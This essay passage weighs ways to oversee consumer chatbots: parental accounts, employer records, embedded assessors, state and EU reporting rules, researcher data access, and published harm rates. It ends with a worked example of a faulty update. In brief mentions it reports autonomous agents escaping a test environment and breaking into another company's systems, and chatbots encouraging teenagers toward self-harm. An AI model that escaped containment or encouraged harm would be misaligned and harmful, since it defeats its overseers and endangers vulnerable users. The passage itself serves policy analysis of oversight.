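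A family account would improve on today's alerts as oversight of the model by showing parents its replies. Parents are also independent of the provider. But each parent would see only one family's conversations, and the bill doesn't require the record to name the model's version. The provider would also supply the tools for analysing the record, so parents who relied on the tools' summaries would depend on the company to point out its own mistakes.

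The bill provides for some wider checks. Within two years, the National Science Foundation would study how chatbots affect children's relationships, including the effects of sycophancy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on whether companies comply and whether the family settings work, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary (2026). Neither study would detect a bad update in time to protect its users.

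### The dispute over family accounts

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, among the bill's supporters. The institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026) argues for similar accounts but doesn't name the bill.

The main example comes from a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 17-year-old called J.F. His parents had banned social media at home and set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but the app store rated Character.AI 12+. He downloaded it at 15. When he stopped talking and lost twenty pounds, his parents searched the phone and found nothing. According to the complaint, they learned only months later that a chatbot had been encouraging him to hurt himself and turning him against them.

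If these allegations are true, J.F.'s parents tried hard to supervise him and still missed it, which undercuts the common suggestion that parents should simply supervise more. Burtell and Thayer want providers to link every minor's account to a parent by default and let the parent choose how much to see, such as a weekly summary or an alert as soon as a conversation looks worrying. This is more flexible than a full record, but they also want alerts for words such as "anxiety", "sex" and "murder", which would probably cause many false alarms.

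The EFF set out its objections in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), a few days before the committee amended the bill. It argues that a central store of teenagers' chats would attract hackers and people suing the family, and that a relative could break into it during a family dispute. It also objects that the bill requires much the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. A 17-year-old can borrow a library book or search Google without a parent's permission, and the EFF sees no reason why asking an AI model the same question should be different.

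The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* also objects that the bill would write one product design into law and is vague about how a company should check that an adult is the child's parent.

The EFF exaggerates when it describes the record as permanent and claims that the bill addresses none of the security risks. The bill sets no minimum storage period, and it forbids companies to reuse data they collect to comply, or to keep it longer than compliance requires. It's unclear whether this limit covers the transcripts themselves, however, and a duty to provide a "full record" gives a company a good excuse to keep everything.

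The institute's best reply to the privacy objection is that the provider often already has the sensitive record, but parents can't see it. Burtell and Thayer point to Adam Raine, whose messages OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm about twice a week in December 2024 and 20 times a week by April 2025. The company did not tell his parents.

But the EFF has a strong answer in the same case, because OpenAI could have acted on those flags without showing anyone a transcript. Under a duty to warn, it could have alerted the parents without exposing every other teenager's conversations, and the amended bill includes such a duty for family accounts. The original bill makes no exception for an abusive parent and doesn't require anyone to tell teenagers that a parent can read their chats. The research on snooping suggests that many teenagers who found out would take their most private conversations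 elsewhere.

The disagreement is hardest to settle over age. A family account can't help a boy who registers as an adult, and the bill doesn't require companies to verify ages. Burtell and Thayer would have app stores verify every user's age and pass it to the apps, which would close much of this gap. The EFF objects to age checks because companies would collect more information about everyone, adults as well as children, perhaps including identity documents or face scans.

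The case for a full record seems strong for a seven-year-old but weak for a 17-year-old, since an alert followed by limited access for a stated reason would deal with most emergencies and reveal far less. The tech companies' interests complicate the argument but don't settle it. Casper reports that a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposes the bill and says parents should rely on the tools they already have, which are largely the ones its members chose to build.

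### Employers

Large employers need better information about the product. They already get the full text of conversations on the accounts they pay for, and more text would do little for oversight. A provider could tell its business customers the date of every update, the exact version behind each reply, any change to the hidden instructions, and its error rates before and after each change.

This would expose no employee and make the existing records much more useful. Someone who saw a fall in quality on 4 March could check whether anything had changed that day. Employers have more influence than parents because they could ask for these terms when they renew a contract. But their interests are narrow. A bank, for example, will press hard for accurate spreadsheets but has little reason to ask how the same model talks to lonely teenagers.

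### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access to the company similar to what its employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

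These arrangements seem generous compared with one that Goyal and colleagues describe. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

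Depending on the agreed access, an embedded assessor may compare two versions of a model, see the hidden instructions and ask an engineer what changed, which no parent or employer can do. The assessor can also report problems directly to the people who can fix them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported that when its testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

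However, an assessor is less independent than a parent or an employer. A mother can read a chat on her child's tablet, or show a bad reply to a newspaper, without anyone's permission. An employer needs the provider's records but can usually complain or leave when it likes. An assessor works in the company's building, on terms the company accepted, and may hope to be invited back. The company's right to redact also matters, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment showed. Even a short delay in disclosure can matter if users are talking to the faulty model in the meantime.

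Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and an AI company. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also define four levels of assurance, meaning how far a reader can rely on an audit. They recommend the lowest level for all leading developers now and the second level soon for the most advanced. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to reach that level.

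Audits also detect only the problems they are designed to check for. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as cyberattacks and stolen models. METR's published work at Anthropic and OpenAI has covered AI research, internal agents and the risk of misaligned models, but not the advice that chatbots give to teenagers.

The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled in June 2026, would require independent child-safety audits every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, with separate columns for independent audits, transparency reports and family accounts.

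### Regulators

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and a description of their procedures. The report can't include personal information, and the office will publish the data.

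A count of suicide and self-harm referrals exposes almost nothing about users, but it is hard to interpret. If referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the chatbot may have become more careful, it may have twice as many users, or more of its users may be in despair. A regulator would need to know how many conversations called for a referral, and someone would have to read a sample of conversations to estimate that. The count also leaves out other harms, so it would not show that a chatbot had encouraged a girl to starve herself.

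Incident reports contain more detail but are filed after the harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53 is narrower. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the breach of Hugging Face did not trigger its reporting duty, because the law defines a critical incident in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk.

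### Researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 31 August 2026 these have included a chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announces that it is now a "very large online search engine" and has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and undergo an independent audit.

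Article 40 of the Act gives outsiders access to data in two ways:

- **Vetted researchers**, under Article 40(4), can request data that isn't public in order to study these risks or test whether the company's remedies work. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.
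- **Other researchers**, including those at nonprofits, can use data that is publicly accessible on the service under Article 40(12). This is useful on Reddit, where most posts are public. It offers much less on ChatGPT, where conversations are private.

Vetted access to other large services opened on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). AlgorithmWatch is already using this access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

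The rules may cover only part of ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a search engine, and OpenAI counts 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, a precedent that counts against this reading. A researcher who asked for data on long, private conversations about dieting might therefore face a legal dispute before getting any.

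If the request succeeded, Article 40 would do well on several tests of oversight. The regulator decides who qualifies, so OpenAI can't choose a friendly researcher. The data could cover far more people than any family or employer sees. The loss of privacy would depend on the request, because one researcher might need only monthly rates for one fault, while another might need to read real conversations under strict security. But the process is likely to take months, and researchers who find a fault can publish it but can't order OpenAI to fix it.

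### The public

Burtell and Thayer would also require providers to publish a quarterly report on the risks they have identified for minors, the safeguards they have in place, and how well those safeguards work. The report would include how often each harm occurs and how many cases the safeguards miss.

OpenAI showed that it could produce some of this information in October 2025, when it estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week express suicidal intent. But it published the figure voluntarily and only once, and didn't separate teenagers from adults.

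Parents who would never read a transcript can read published rates, and journalists can use them to compare companies. The rates don't directly expose any conversation, though reports that describe clusters of chats can leak details, as the attack on a copy of Clio showed. Producing the rates still intrudes on privacy, because counting missed cases requires reading some unflagged conversations, including those of teenagers who were well.

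The provider writes these reports, so they need an outside check. Quarterly averages can also hide a short-lived fault. If an update made one kind of harmful reply ten times as common and the provider withdrew the update after four days, the average for a 90-day quarter would rise by only 40%. Reporting a separate rate for each version would make the fault much easier to see.

### One bad update under each scheme

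Suppose a provider releases an update that makes its chatbot more likely to encourage restrictive eating, but only in long conversations. In this invented example, the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 1 in 1,000 is a long one about food or weight. The update raises the share of those in which the chatbot encourages restrictive eating from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, or from 50 conversations a day to 500.

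| Who receives what | Who would notice, and how soon | Could they trace it to the update? | Whose words would someone read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: her own chats | She might that night, unless the advice is what she wants to hear | Only if the export names the version | Her own, if she sends them |
| Parent: an alert | Within hours at best, but about the girl and not the model | No | Hers, by the company's reviewers |
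| Parent: the full record | Whenever the parent reads the right chat | No | Everything she wrote |
| Employer: the account record | Probably nobody, since few staff discuss dieting at work | Perhaps, from dates and model names | Employees' |
| Embedded assessor: internal data | Within days or weeks, if the scope covers it | Yes | Those of a sample of users |
| Vetted EU researcher: requested data | After months, if the law covers the chat function | If the data include versions | A sample's, or nobody's if the data are only rates |
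| California: yearly referral count | Nobody, because it doesn't cover eating disorders | No | Nobody's outside the company |
| EU: report of a serious incident | After somebody is badly hurt | Only if the company investigates | Probably the victim's |
| Public: quarterly rates | Up to three months later or more, if eating is a listed risk | Only with a rate for each version | Nobody's outside the company |

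An average family with 2,000 conversations a year would have about a 10% chance of encountering the fault in that time. A girl with an eating disorder who talks to the chatbot about food every night would have a 50% chance of encountering it within two weeks. Her mother could read the reply and be horrified, but she wouldn't know that the chatbot had behaved better a month earlier.

The embedded assessor could also miss the fault. Suppose the assessor runs a detector over a million conversations from each version. The detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It would produce about 1,004 alarms for the old version and 1,040 for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

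If the assessor instead looked only at the 1,000 or so long conversations about food in each sample, the result would be clear. Even with a much worse false alarm rate of 1 in 100, the detector would flag about 14 conversations from the old version and 50 from the new one, and someone would need to read only those 64 to confirm the fault. But the assessor would have to know where to look, which the girl or her mother could show them by reporting one bad reply.

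None of these schemes seems to require a provider to pass such reports to its embedded assessors. If one did, the mother could send in a few lines of one chat and keep the rest of her daughter's conversations private, and the assessor could find out whether the update had changed the replies other people were getting.
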